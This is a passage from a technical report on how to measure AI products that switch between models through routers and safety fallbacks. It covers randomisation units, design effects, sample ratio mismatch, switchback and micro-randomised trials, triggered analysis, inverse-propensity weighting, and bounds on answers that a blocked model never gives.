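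*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared models in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, by randomly assigning one to each conversation. Users who returned to a conversation got the same model, but their next conversation could use a different one. The study covered 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, so some users probably used more than one model. Someone who has just used the better model might rate the other more harshly. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) analyses a similar problem with judges, whose earlier cases can change how they respond to an algorithm's predictions in later ones.

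Randomising users does not always stop one group from affecting the other. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's router on user feedback, and if both groups' feedback trains the same router, feedback from group B can change the routing in group A. A slow model in group B could also load the shared servers and cause more failovers in group A. In such cases, the company can give all users the same version at any one time and randomly choose the version for each block of time.

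Whatever the unit, random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a version, not the effect of a particular conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that the user and the chatbot produce a conversation jointly. In a product with a safety fallback, the user's questions help determine whether the answering model switches. A sound analysis therefore compares everyone assigned to A with everyone assigned to B, as Tannenbaum did by including visitors who never opened the chat. Comparing sessions that switched with those that did not would reintroduce selection bias.

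Some treatments are also too risky to randomise. *RAW* (2026) notes that in an A/B test of a refusal policy, one group has to receive answers to the risky prompts that the policy would refuse. Turning off a safety classifier for half of users poses the same problem. A company can more easily randomise cost-based routing, or which model takes over after a block.

### The price of randomising whole sessions

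Turns in the same session tend to have similar outcomes, because they share a user, a topic and a history. The intra-session correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. If every session has n turns, randomising by session increases the variance of the estimate by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 20 turns per session and a correlation of 0.1 between turns in the same session, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. A test with 500 sessions (10,000 turns) then has as much information as about 3,450 independent turns. With a correlation of 0.3, it would have as much as about 1,490.

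In the example with the strong and weak models, with 10,000 turns, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points when the company randomises by turn and 1.5 points when it randomises by session. The larger standard error is worth accepting because the turn-level test misses 10 points of carryover.

Analysts who randomise by session still have to account for the correlation between turns in the same session. If they treat the turns as independent and the design effect is 2.9, they will find a "significant" difference between two identical models about 25% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. One remedy is to estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which here means repeatedly resampling whole conversations instead of single turns.

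Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, tested how much dependence between turns affects correlations between turn-level measures and labels. In 202 conversations between people and language models, 46.2% of the associations that passed a test pooling all turns failed once the analysis allowed for dependence. Those conversations came from only four people, one of whom supplied 79% of the data. In a set of counselling dialogues, resampling whole recordings widened the confidence intervals by a median factor of 1.725, which corresponds to a design effect of about 3.0. In three other public collections, at most 5.3% of the associations failed. The right correction therefore has to be estimated from the product's own data.

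The number of sessions can also limit tests of routers. *LLMRouter* (2026) scored routers by how often they chose the answer that real users preferred. It kept training and test sessions separate, which left only eight for testing. The best router agreed with users 77.1% of the time and the next best 73.7%, but eight sessions are too few to establish that gap with much confidence.

Session length creates another problem because it can depend on the model. In the OpenHands test, sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages than those with Claude Sonnet 4, and users rated them lower. An average over turns would give less weight to the GPT-5 sessions that users abandoned early. Averaging within each session or user first avoids this.

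Fewer messages can also mean that the agent needed less help, so message count alone doesn't measure quality. A bug in Microsoft's search engine Bing once showed users very poor results, yet raised queries per user by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%.

### Carryover between experiments at Bing

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains that bug and four other puzzling results from Microsoft. One of the four came from carryover between experiments. Bing sorted users into fixed groups, called buckets, and reused them from one experiment to the next. Some experiments then changed measures unrelated to the feature under test, and many of these effects disappeared when Microsoft reran the experiments with more users.

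To see how long such effects lasted, Microsoft gave two groups of users the same product for 7 days, different versions for 47 days, and then the same product again. The difference in sessions per user lasted until about the third week after the experiment. In a second case, a bug gave one group a very bad experience, and that group had not fully recovered after three months.

Microsoft's remedy was to reassign users to groups for each experiment. The software computes a user's group from the user ID and a seed number, so a new seed spreads the people affected by the last experiment evenly across the new groups. The drawback is that experiments can no longer share one control group.

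Companies that test language models could have the same problem. Suppose a company gives a group of users a fallback that performs badly, then reuses the group to test a better one. The users may have learned to ask simpler questions or come back less often, and the company would wrongly attribute this behaviour to the better fallback. Reassigning users at random would remove the bias between the groups, though both would still contain some people with lower expectations. It also would not prevent carryover within a session.

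### A/A tests and sample ratio mismatch

An A/A test gives both groups the same product, so any difference between them must come from chance or from a fault in the assignment, logging or analysis. At the usual 95% confidence level, about 5% of A/A tests should show a significant difference. Kohavi and colleagues recommend running them continuously. They can also test a new seed on past data by comparing how the new groups behaved before the experiment, and they choose another seed if the groups already differed. Tannenbaum ran an A/A test on each site before his trial, and 98 of 100 sites passed, which is no fewer than we would expect at that level.

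A sample ratio mismatch occurs when the numbers of users or sessions in the groups differ from the planned split by more than chance would explain. The usual check is a chi-squared test, which compares the observed count O in each group with the expected count E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose that a company assigns 20,000 sessions evenly between Fable 5.2 with a fallback and an Opus model. A classifier fires in 5% of the Fable sessions, and the logging software files those 500 sessions under the name of the model that took over. An analyst who keeps only sessions labelled "Fable 5.2" or with the control model's name could then see either of two patterns:

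1. If the fallback is a third model, the 500 sessions drop out. The counts are 9,500 and 10,000, against an expected 9,750 each, so χ² = 2 × 250² / 9,750 = 12.8. A mismatch at least this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000.
2. If the fallback is the same model as the control, the 500 sessions move to the other group. The counts are 9,500 and 10,500, so χ² = 2 × 500² / 10,000 = 50, which would almost never occur by chance.

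Both would fail the check at Microsoft, which uses a strict threshold of 5 in 10,000, according to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*. The result depends on sample size as well as the ratio. With a tenth of the sessions, counts of 950 and 1,000 give χ² = 1.3, and the check would miss the same fault.

Losing these sessions also biases the score. If both products succeed in 75% of sessions, but the 500 that fell back succeed in only 30%, dropping them raises Fable's recorded success rate to 77.4%. A similar bias occurred in a test on Microsoft's MSN website, where adding items to an image carousel seemed to reduce engagement. The new version had engaged some users so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them, and correcting the error reversed the result.

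In one analysis, about 6% of Microsoft's A/B tests had group sizes that differed from the planned split by more than chance would likely explain. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a test of a conversational assistant with 1,328 users in one group and 1,346 in the other. If the planned split was even, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 73% of the time (χ² = 0.12).

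The check cannot detect a loss that is equal in both groups. If a company compares two versions of Fable with the same classifier and the logs are missing 5% of sessions from each, the split stays even while both scores are too high. Comparing the number of sessions assigned with the number analysed would reveal the loss.

Mismatches are also common when analysts look only at the users whom a change could have affected. At LinkedIn, about 10% of such tests used to have one. An analyst studying a new cost-based router might want only the sessions in which it switched models, but the control group has none. Microsoft's solution is counterfactual logging, which here would mean running the new router silently in the control group and recording when it would have switched. The comparison is fair if it includes every session from the first actual or would-be switch onwards, because the two groups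 have had the same treatment until then.

### Switchback experiments

In a switchback experiment, a company repeatedly switches one unit, often a whole system, between two treatments at random. A ride-hailing company, for example, might change the pricing rule for a whole city every few hours, because drivers who get different rules at the same time would affect each other. The drawback is carryover, where the treatment in one period affects results in the next.

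Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that carryover lasts for at most m periods. If wₜ is the treatment in period t, the outcome depends only on

wₜ₋ₘ, …, wₜ

"Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments" compares periods in which the current and previous m treatments were all A with periods in which they were all B, where m is the number of periods a treatment's effect can carry over. Switching too often leaves few such periods, while switching too rarely leaves few independent comparisons. The paper's optimal design flips a fair coin about once every m periods to choose the treatment, with longer blocks at the start and end. For 12 periods and m = 2, the flips come at the start of periods 1, 5, 7 and 9.

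*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) assumes instead that carryover decays exponentially but never ends completely. After a time d, the remaining effect is proportional to exp(−d / t_mix), where t_mix sets the speed of the decay. The experimenter discards the data from a fixed period after each switch. If t_mix is one hour and that period is three hours, about 5% of the initial carryover remains when the period ends.

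Either assumption could be reasonable for server load, which may return to normal within hours. Both are less plausible for users' trust, given that the effects at Bing lasted for weeks or months. The experiment also needs a rule for sessions that are still open when the system switches, such as keeping them on the version they started with.

A company could also apply the design within a session, with turns as the periods. However, a model can read the whole conversation at every turn, and a file that an earlier model edited stays edited, so carryover may not end after any number of turns m. If carryover can last for the whole session, only sessions that never switched models provide usable data on the later turns, and it is simpler to randomise by session.

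### Micro-randomised trials

Researchers in mobile health randomise the same person many times, because an app may have several opportunities a day to send a message. *Evaluation Methods Applied to Digital Health Interventions* describes the HeartSteps trial by Klasnja and colleagues, in which each participant had five decision points a day for 42 days, or up to 210 randomisations. Each randomisation was independent of the previous ones and of the participant's earlier responses.

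These micro-randomised trials are the closest existing design to randomising the model at every turn. They mainly estimate the proximal effect, which is the effect of one treatment on the outcome soon afterwards. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, define it in essence as

E[ Yₜ₊₁(past, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(past, 0) ]

Here, "past" means the treatments the person has already received, 1 means sending a message at time t, and 0 means not sending it. They also define a lag-k effect on the outcome k decision points later, with treatments in between still assigned as the trial specifies. The method does not assume that an effect ends after a certain time. The researchers choose which lags to study, and a single lag excludes effects that appear earlier or later.

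The proximal effect is an average over the earlier treatments, so it can change with the randomisation probabilities. In the earlier example, suppose the strong model succeeds on 80% of turns whichever model answered the previous turn, while the weak one still does better after a strong answer. The measured difference is 25 percentage points if each model gets half of the turns, but 21 if the strong model gets 90%. Boruvka and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the distribution of treatments alongside the effect.

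Some decision points are unsuitable for randomisation. *MCMTC* describes a trial design in which an app that helps people resist smoking never sends them prompts while they are driving. A model-switching product could similarly randomise only turns that either model can safely answer. Fresh and Shin show that such an experiment identifies the effect only for the conversation histories at which randomisation took place. A company could use it to decide whether to send more routine turns to a cheaper model, but not to learn what would happen on the turns that a safety classifier blocks.

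### The switch notice as a treatment

A visible fallback switches the model and notifies the user of the switch. A user who sees the notice may edit the question, retry with the requested model or leave, even if the fallback's answer is just as good. An A/B test that compares a visible fallback with no fallback therefore measures the combined effect of the change of model and the notice.

Labels can have a strong effect. In an earlier experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues, which Tannenbaum cites, chatbots sold as well as proficient human workers when customers did not know they were talking to a bot. Telling customers before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. A notice that one AI model has replaced another is probably much less off-putting, so this result is not an estimate of its effect. When Tannenbaum compared two sales agents, he avoided the problem by giving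 both the same interface and the same disclosure that they were AI.

A notice can also distort ratings by changing who gives them. Suppose the fallback answers well in 700 of 1,000 sessions. After seeing the notice, 10% of users with a good answer and 50% of those with a bad one leave without rating it. The remaining ratings come from 630 good sessions and 150 bad ones, so the fallback appears to succeed 81% of the time instead of 70%. When users retry, a count of turns would exaggerate the failure, because a user who rewords one question three times produces several poor turns from a single problem.

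An experiment could separate the two effects with four groups that combine either model with or without a notice, but one group would see a false notice and another would get the kind of hidden switch that angered ChatGPT users. A company could instead ask volunteers to agree that either of two models may answer, and hide the model's name from all of them. This would measure the effect of the model without the notice. To study the notice, the company could show a true one after every fallback and randomly vary its wording or position. Each user should always get the same version, because someone who sees a notice today may phrase tomorrow's questions differently.

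## Logging and attribution: estimating each model's effect from records

Most records of a model-switching product come from ordinary use, in which a router or classifier selected the model by some criteria. An analyst has to correct for those criteria to estimate how good each model is. This is often possible for single turns but much harder for long sessions. When a classifier always blocks the requested model on certain questions, no correction can recover that model's missing answers.

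### Requested, assigned and answering models

Logs need to distinguish the requested model, the answering model and the assigned model, which is the one to which the router first sent the request. The three can differ, as in this session through Anthropic's API, with Fable 5 requested and Opus 4.8 as the fallback:

| Turn | Requested | Assigned | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
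| Question that a classifier blocks | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Follow-up a minute later | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |

The follow-up goes straight to Opus 4.8 because of sticky routing. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API stores a record of which model took over a conversation for about an hour, though it may try the requested model again at any time. A log that omits the assigned model has identical entries for the last two turns. An analyst who counted both as blocks would overestimate how often the classifier fires.

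In the Claude app, the menu stays on Opus after a fallback, so a log would show Opus as the requested model for the follow-up even though the user never chose it. The analyst therefore also needs a record of which model the user selected at the start of the session.

OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software, has separate fields for the requested model and the model that generated the response, but its *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI Metrics* requires only the first and recommends the second. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also names each logged call after the requested model, so a chart grouped by that name would attribute a fallback model's answers to the requested model.

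The reason for the switch also matters. Anthropic documents a marker that gives the classifier's category at each handoff, but UK AISI states that the API does not report the category once a fallback has answered. They may be describing different versions of the API, so evaluators should check a real response before relying on this field.

### Comparing sessions by assignment

The safest way to analyse a randomised experiment is to compare everyone assigned to one version with everyone assigned to the other, whatever happened afterwards. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. Its estimates are noisy because most sessions never involve a switch.

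Suppose a company runs 20,000 sessions on Fable 5, randomly assigning half to fallback model 1 and half to fallback model 2. The same classifier fires in 5% of sessions in each group. Those sessions succeed 60% of the time with model 1 and 70% with model 2, while the other sessions succeed 75% of the time in both groups. Model 2 raises the overall success rate by 0.5 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.6 points, so the experiment would probably miss the improvement.

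Triggered analysis compares only the sessions in which the difference between versions could have mattered. Here, that means the 500 sessions in each group in which the classifier fired. The difference is now 10 points, with a standard error of 3. To get the effect on the whole product, the analyst multiplies by the trigger rate, a step called dilution:

overall effect = trigger rate × effect in triggered sessions = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points

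Dilution also shrinks the standard error, from 3 points to 0.15. If a share r of sessions trigger, the triggered estimate has about 1/r times the variance of an estimate from all sessions, because it uses less data. Dilution then multiplies that variance by r², so the final variance is about r times that of the all-session estimate. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) gives the same rule of thumb, with a 20-fold reduction in variance at a trigger rate of 5%.

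The analyst has to identify triggered sessions the same way in both groups. If only one group has a router that can switch models, the company can run the router silently in the other group and log its decisions, as the previous section described. This takes little compute when it requires only a routing decision, but more when the analyst has to run both versions to see whether their outputs differ. According to *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024), checking only a sample can help, and the resulting bias is inversely proportional to the sample size.

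When silent logging is impossible, Deng and colleagues use the fact that people who never trigger a feature should be unaffected by it. They reweight the control group to resemble the untriggered people in the treatment group, then use any remaining difference between the two to remove noise from the overall estimate. In one experiment at Airbnb, this cut the variance by a factor of 60. The method suits a test of the same requested model with and without a router, but not a comparison of two different requested models, because then every session could be affected.

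Triggered analysis should also keep the turns after the trigger. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, give the example of a search engine that suggests a corrected spelling. The benefit appears on the next page, after the user clicks the suggestion. The harm from a poor fallback answer may likewise appear two turns later, in a turn attributed to the requested model.

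Dilution, which multiplies the triggered effect by the trigger rate, can give the wrong overall effect when the measure is an average for each user. In an example from Deng and Hu, a new feature makes one of a person's two sessions 100 milliseconds faster and one of another person's ten sessions 20 milliseconds faster. Their average savings per session are 50 and 2 milliseconds, so the mean across users is 26. Multiplying the average triggered saving (60) by the average trigger rate (30%) gives only 18. The same error would occur with fallbacks if people who trigger them often are affected more by each one.

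### The bias from dropping switched sessions

Removing every session with a fallback leaves groups that are no longer comparable, because whether a session switches models depends on what happened after random assignment.

Suppose two versions of a product each receive 900 ordinary sessions and 100 sensitive ones. Both versions succeed in 80% of ordinary sessions and 40% of sensitive ones, with or without a fallback, so each has an overall success rate of 76%. The classifier triggers the fallback in 20 of the sensitive sessions in version 1 and 80 in version 2. If the analyst drops those sessions, version 1 scores 76.7% and version 2 scores 79.1%. Version 2 looks better because it switches more often, so the analyst has dropped more of its sensitive sessions.

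*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) describes a LinkedIn test of a widget that promoted a new feature. The site stopped showing the widget to members who had clicked it or seen it more than twice, and the code checked for this before recording which group a member was in. Only members in the treatment group could meet either condition, so that group's most active members went missing from later counts and the widget looked worse than it was. LinkedIn fixed the problem by recording the group first. A company that tests a fallback model should likewise record the assignment before the classifier runs.

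Restricting who enters the analysis can cause the same bias. Chen and colleagues describe a LinkedIn test of job recommendations for members who were not actively looking for work. The better algorithm got more members to view jobs, so another model reclassified those members as active job seekers, which removed them from the test. An analysis limited to sessions without sensitive topics would be biased in this way if one model led users to ask sensitive follow-up questions more often.

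### Inverse-propensity weighting

Without a randomised experiment, an analyst can still use the router's propensities. If the router sends a model only one in five turns of a certain kind, each turn that the model answers can stand for five. Inverse-propensity weighting therefore divides each rating by the probability that the model would answer that turn:

V̂(m) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[Aᵢ = m] · Yᵢ / p(m | Xᵢ, Hᵢ)

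Here n is the number of turns, and 1[Aᵢ = m] is 1 if model m answered turn i and 0 otherwise. Among turns with the same request and history, model m answers a share p and gets an average rating of q, so the average of 1[A = m] · Y is p · q, and dividing by p gives q. Averaging over all turns gives the average rating model m would have received if it had answered every turn, with the histories as they were. This equals the model-alone value only if there is no carryover.

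For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 turns are easy and 200 are hard. Model A succeeds on 90% of easy turns and 40% of hard ones, while model B succeeds on 95% and 60%. The router sends 5% of the easy turns and 80% of the hard ones to B.

| | Easy turns answered | Good answers | Hard turns answered | Good answers | Raw success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 760 | 684 | 40 | 16 | 87.5% |
| Model B | 40 | 38 | 160 | 96 | 67% |

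B is better on both kinds of turn but looks 20.5 points worse. The weighted estimates are

A: (684 / 0.95 + 16 / 0.20) / 1,000 = (720 + 80) / 1,000 = 80%

B: (38 / 0.05 + 96 / 0.80) / 1,000 = (760 + 120) / 1,000 = 88%

These are the success rates the models would have had on all 1,000 turns. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a medical case with the same reversal. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive treatment in 83%, although surgery did better for both small and large stones. Doctors had mostly given the less invasive treatment to patients with small stones. Weighting the published counts by stone size gives 83% for surgery and 78% for the other treatment.

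The corrected estimates are less precise than the raw ones. Each of B's 40 easy turns counts 20 times, so one more failure among them would lower B's estimate by 2 points. B's standard error is about 12 points, mostly because the number of easy turns it receives varies by chance. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n reduces the standard error to about 3 points. Even then, B's 8-point lead is only about twice the standard error of the lead.

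A doubly robust estimate can also reduce the noise. It starts with a statistical model's predictions of the ratings and uses the weighted records only to correct their errors. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

Bottou and colleagues tested the weighting on Bing. They randomly varied the minimum score an advertisement needed to appear above the search results, across 22 million result pages over five weeks. They used these records to estimate what would have happened if the minimum scores had been about 18% lower. Results from a separate group of pages that used the lower minimums closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

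*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) uses a simpler version of the idea. A contextual bandit is a rule that chooses one option for each request and learns only how that option did. If a website has shown articles at random, an analyst can test a new rule by keeping only the visits where the article shown was the one the rule would have chosen. With 20 equally likely articles, this keeps about one visit in 20. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) found in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* that such estimates agreed well with live tests on Yahoo's front page.

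A system that picks models at random for logging can pick some more often than others. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that choosing evenly among all options can give very inaccurate estimates when the rule under study uses only a few of them. A company interested mainly in how a cheap model handles hard questions should send that model more of them than an even split would.

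In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) took a benchmark in which 13 language models had answered each prompt, hid all but one answer per prompt, and trained routers on the remaining data. When only accuracy counted, a router that ignored how the answers had been selected scored 66.9. Their best method, which corrected for selection, scored 85.0, close to the 86.0 of a router trained on all the answers. The methods also differed in other ways, so the correction may not account for the whole improvement.

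Weighting works only if the request and the logged history include everything that affected both the routing and the chance of success. A company can meet this condition by logging the router's actual probabilities. Outsiders have to estimate them, and Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough. If a router also uses the customer's plan, and customers on expensive plans ask harder questions, weights based on the prompt alone may be wrong.

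### Earlier answers that affect later routing

Weighting each turn separately treats the earlier conversation as fixed. To estimate what would happen if one model answered a whole session, the analyst also has to account for how that model's early answers change later requests. A poor answer may leave the user with a harder problem, and the router may then choose a stronger model because the next request is hard. Statisticians call this time-varying confounding.

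*Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* describes a double bind. The severity of a woman's depression affects whether she takes antidepressants later in pregnancy, so researchers want to adjust for it. But earlier antidepressants also affect that severity, so adjusting for it removes part of the drug's effect.

The same problem arises in a two-turn session with models A and B. Each model is equally likely to answer the first turn. The second request is hard 60% of the time after an answer by A and 20% of the time after an answer by B. The routing and success rates on the second turn are the same as before, and the session succeeds if the second answer is good.

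| Method | A answers both turns | B answers both turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 78% | 67% | −11 points |
| Adjustment for the difficulty of the second request | 70% | 81% | +11 points |
| Weighting by both routing decisions | 60% | 88% | +28 points |

The 28 points are correct. The raw comparison is wrong because the router sends B mostly hard requests. The adjustment corrects for that, but it also treats the difficulty of the second request as unrelated to the first answer, so it leaves out one of B's main advantages, that its answers make the next request easier.

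The epidemiologist James Robins developed methods for this problem, including marginal structural models, which weight each person's record by the whole history of treatment. For a session of T turns that model m answered throughout, the weight is

w = 1 / [ p₁(m) × p₂(m) × … × p_T(m) ]

where pₜ(m) is the probability, given the request and history at turn t, that the router chooses m. In the example, a session that A answered throughout gets a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.95), or 2.1, if the second request was easy, and 1 / (0.5 × 0.20), or 10, if it was hard. The weights undo the routing at each turn and leave intact the effect of A's first answer on the second request. Another of Robins's methods, the g-formula, estimates how each answer changes the next request and then simulates sessions with one model throughout.

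Researchers have used marginal structural models to study HIV treatment, which doctors may interrupt because of symptoms that also predict a patient's outcome. *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* stresses that the estimate is unreliable if an unmeasured factor affects both treatment and outcome. A company with complete logs can avoid this problem more easily than doctors can, because it can record exactly what its router used to choose each model.

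### The cost of long sessions

The weights grow quickly with the number of turns because each turn multiplies the weight by another factor. If the requested model has the same propensity at every turn, the number of usable sessions in 1,000 is simply 1,000 × pᵀ:

| Requested model's propensity at each turn | 5 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 951 | 818 | 605 |
| 0.9 | 590 | 122 | 5 |
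| 0.5 | 31 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

At a propensity of 0.9, estimating the model-alone value over 50 turns takes about 115 times as many sessions as estimating it with the same precision over 5 turns. Real propensities also vary between turns, so a few sessions with very large weights can dominate the result.

A better formula cannot fully remove this problem. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs two environments, one where a rule has a value of 0 and one where the same rule has a value of 1. Their records look identical unless a session contains a rare revealing observation. If that happens with probability p in each session, the best method has a ½(1 − p)ⁿ chance of picking the wrong environment after n sessions. For example, if the observation appears only when ten fair coin flips all come up heads, p is 1 in 1,024, and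 the best method is still wrong about 19% of the time after 1,000 sessions.

Gonuguntla points out that weighting breaks down over 50-step agent runs, and that one model's records rarely contain what another would have written because a language model can produce unlimited different texts. Weighting the router's choices instead of the text avoids the second problem but not the first. Given the model and the history, the wording of an answer has the same probability in the records and in the scenario under study, so these probabilities cancel and only the routing probabilities remain in the weight.

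A model's recorded result on a task is not a sound basis for predicting what happens after a switch to that model. Gonuguntla predicted the outcome of switches this way, using the second model's separate run on the same task, then carried out the switches. In the five cases where either the prediction or the switched run was a success, the prediction was wrong every time. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they cast clear doubt on the assumption that the second model's own run would go the same way after a switch.

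An analyst can keep the weights manageable by asking a narrower question. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) weights each turn separately and does not claim an unbiased estimate of a coaching strategy's long-term value. An analyst can also study a small change to the router instead of the use of a single model throughout. Each weight is then the new probability of the router's choice divided by the old one. If the change raises B's share from 10% to 12% at every turn, the records keep about 80% of their effective sample size even over 50 turns. Logs can therefore be quite informative about a slightly different served system even when they contain almost no information about the model-alone value.

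### Turns that the requested model never answers

Every weighting formula divides by a propensity, so the propensity must be above zero. This positivity condition requires that each model of interest had some chance of answering every kind of request and history the question covers. A deterministic safety classifier violates it. If the classifier blocks every request above a certain score, the requested model's propensity on those requests is zero, and the logs contain none of its complete answers to them. At most, the logs contain partial answers that an output classifier interrupted, and Anthropic tells developers to discard those.

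In the 1,000-turn example, suppose the router sends all the hard turns to B. A's weighted estimate then includes only its easy turns:

(684 / 0.95) / 1,000 = 72%

The correct value is still 80%. The missing 8 points are the good answers A would have given on the hard turns (20% × 40%). *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) shows that the bias always equals the expected outcome on the unsupported choices. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 90%, which is A's success rate on easy turns. With more data, the two estimates would converge to 72% and 90%, not 80%.

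Estimated propensities can hide the problem. A statistical model fitted without the classifier's exact rule may estimate a 1% chance that the requested model answers a flagged turn. The condition then seems to hold, but the records still contain no answers from the requested model on those turns to weight.

If the fallback model answers only flagged turns, the logs contain none of its answers to ordinary turns and none of the blocked model's answers to flagged ones. The records therefore provide no comparison of the two models on either kind of turn. Fallbacks caused by outages or usage limits may supply some of the missing answers to ordinary turns, but not the blocked model's answers to flagged ones.

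*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) compares several ways to train a new rule from such records and finds that considering only rules close to the recorded choices is particularly effective. For an evaluator, this means limiting claims about Fable 5 to unflagged questions, because the logs can't support claims about how it handles everything users ask.

### Comparisons near the threshold

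If the classifier switches models at a fixed score threshold, requests just below and just above it should be similar, although different models answer them. A regression discontinuity design estimates the effect of switching from the jump in outcomes at the threshold. For example, if the requested model succeeds on 62% of requests just below the threshold and the fallback on 55% of those just above, switching lowers the success rate on borderline requests by an estimated 7 points. With 500 requests on each side, the standard error would be about 3 points.

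The method assumes that success would have changed smoothly with the score if one model had answered everything. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that such designs can fail in subtle ways and cites irregularities in Chilean data on school class sizes. In a chat product, users who reword blocked requests until they pass could be overrepresented just below the threshold. An analyst can check for this by looking for a pile-up of requests there and by using only the first attempt in each session. Any notice telling users that the model has switched also first appears at the threshold, so the jump in success there includes the notice's effect.

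*Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) extends the approach to algorithms that base their decisions on many inputs instead of one score, by comparing cases near the boundary between decisions. In either version, the analyst needs the classifier's scores or the ability to rerun it, so the refusal category that Anthropic gives developers is not enough.

The estimate also applies only to borderline requests, which are probably ambiguous questions, such as a student asking how viruses spread. These requests are poor evidence about clear requests for malware, where the requested model might be much more capable than the fallback or might refuse. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that analysts who extend the fitted curves away from the threshold can only "expect (or hope?)" that the curves still hold.

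### Bounds on the missing answers

An analyst can also calculate the lowest and highest possible values, as with Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond. In the example where every hard turn goes to B, A's value must lie between 72%, if A would fail on all 200 hard turns, and 92%, if it would succeed on all of them. This range requires no assumption about the missing answers, but it is as wide as the share of turns A never gets.

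Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow such ranges by assuming that similar requests have similar success rates. Suppose the success rate can change by at most 5 percentage points for each unit of distance between requests. If a model succeeds on 70% of one kind of answered request, its success rate on flagged requests two units away must be between 60% and 80%. For flagged requests eight units away, the range is 30% to 100%.

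The result depends heavily on the 5-point limit. Records of answered requests can show that the limit is too small for those requests, but they cannot confirm that it holds for flagged ones. The assumption is least convincing when the classifier targets a skill in which the blocked model is unusually strong, because success could then change sharply near the boundary.

Bottou and colleagues use bounds for turns that a model answers very rarely, as well as for those it never answers. They remove records with extreme weights and add a range for what those records might have contributed. They report the uncertainty from this range separately from sampling error. If the range is wide, the company needs to randomise more on the turns the model rarely or never answers, and if the sampling error is large, it needs more data of the same kind.

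### Offline runs by authorised testers

An authorised tester can see how the model would have answered blocked requests by giving them to the same model without the classifiers, which for Fable 5 is Mythos 5. The tester takes a random sample of flagged turns with their full histories, generates one answer from Mythos 5 and one from the fallback, and has graders compare the two without knowing which model wrote each.

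The sample can be small because it only has to cover the flagged turns. In the example, 200 graded answers by A to hard questions would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Since hard questions make up a fifth of all turns, this adds only 0.7 points of uncertainty to A's overall score:

0.8 × 90% (from the logs) + 0.2 × 40% (from the offline run) = 80%

Grading is usually the main expense. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that, for language models in general, expert judgments cost more than generating text. AI judges cost less than experts but can be biased in favour of one model, for instance if they overrate flattering answers. To catch this, testers need expert grades for some answers from each model, especially on flagged topics, where a judge that works well on ordinary questions may be unreliable.

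Privacy and safety concerns limit who can do this work, since the sample consists of real conversations that a classifier flagged as dangerous. Testers may also have to work quickly. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic required Fable 5 users to accept that it would keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. A tester who relies on those records may be unable to review a fallback from the previous quarter.

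An offline answer to a single turn also leaves out the rest of the session. The later turns in the log respond to the fallback's answer, so nobody knows what the user would have asked after a different one. For coding agents, testers can recreate the files and let each model continue. Gonuguntla did this by re-executing the recorded commands in a fresh environment, and 707 of 708 attempts reproduced the original return codes exactly. Testers can't recreate a person's reaction to a different answer, so in conversations, offline runs can supply the missing answers for flagged turns but not the turns that follow.

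## What the cases share, and a measurement plan that follows

The cases differ in what made the system switch, how long the switch lasted and what the published numbers measured.

| Case | Trigger | Labelled? | How long it lasts | Who can see the log | What the published number measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's router, August 2025 | Type and complexity of the conversation, need for tools, explicit requests | Not at launch; on hover later that month | One message | OpenAI | Model-alone value of single components |
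| ChatGPT's safety routing, September 2025 | Distress and other sensitive topics | If the user asked | One message | OpenAI | Served-system value (the estimated 65% fall in undesired responses) |
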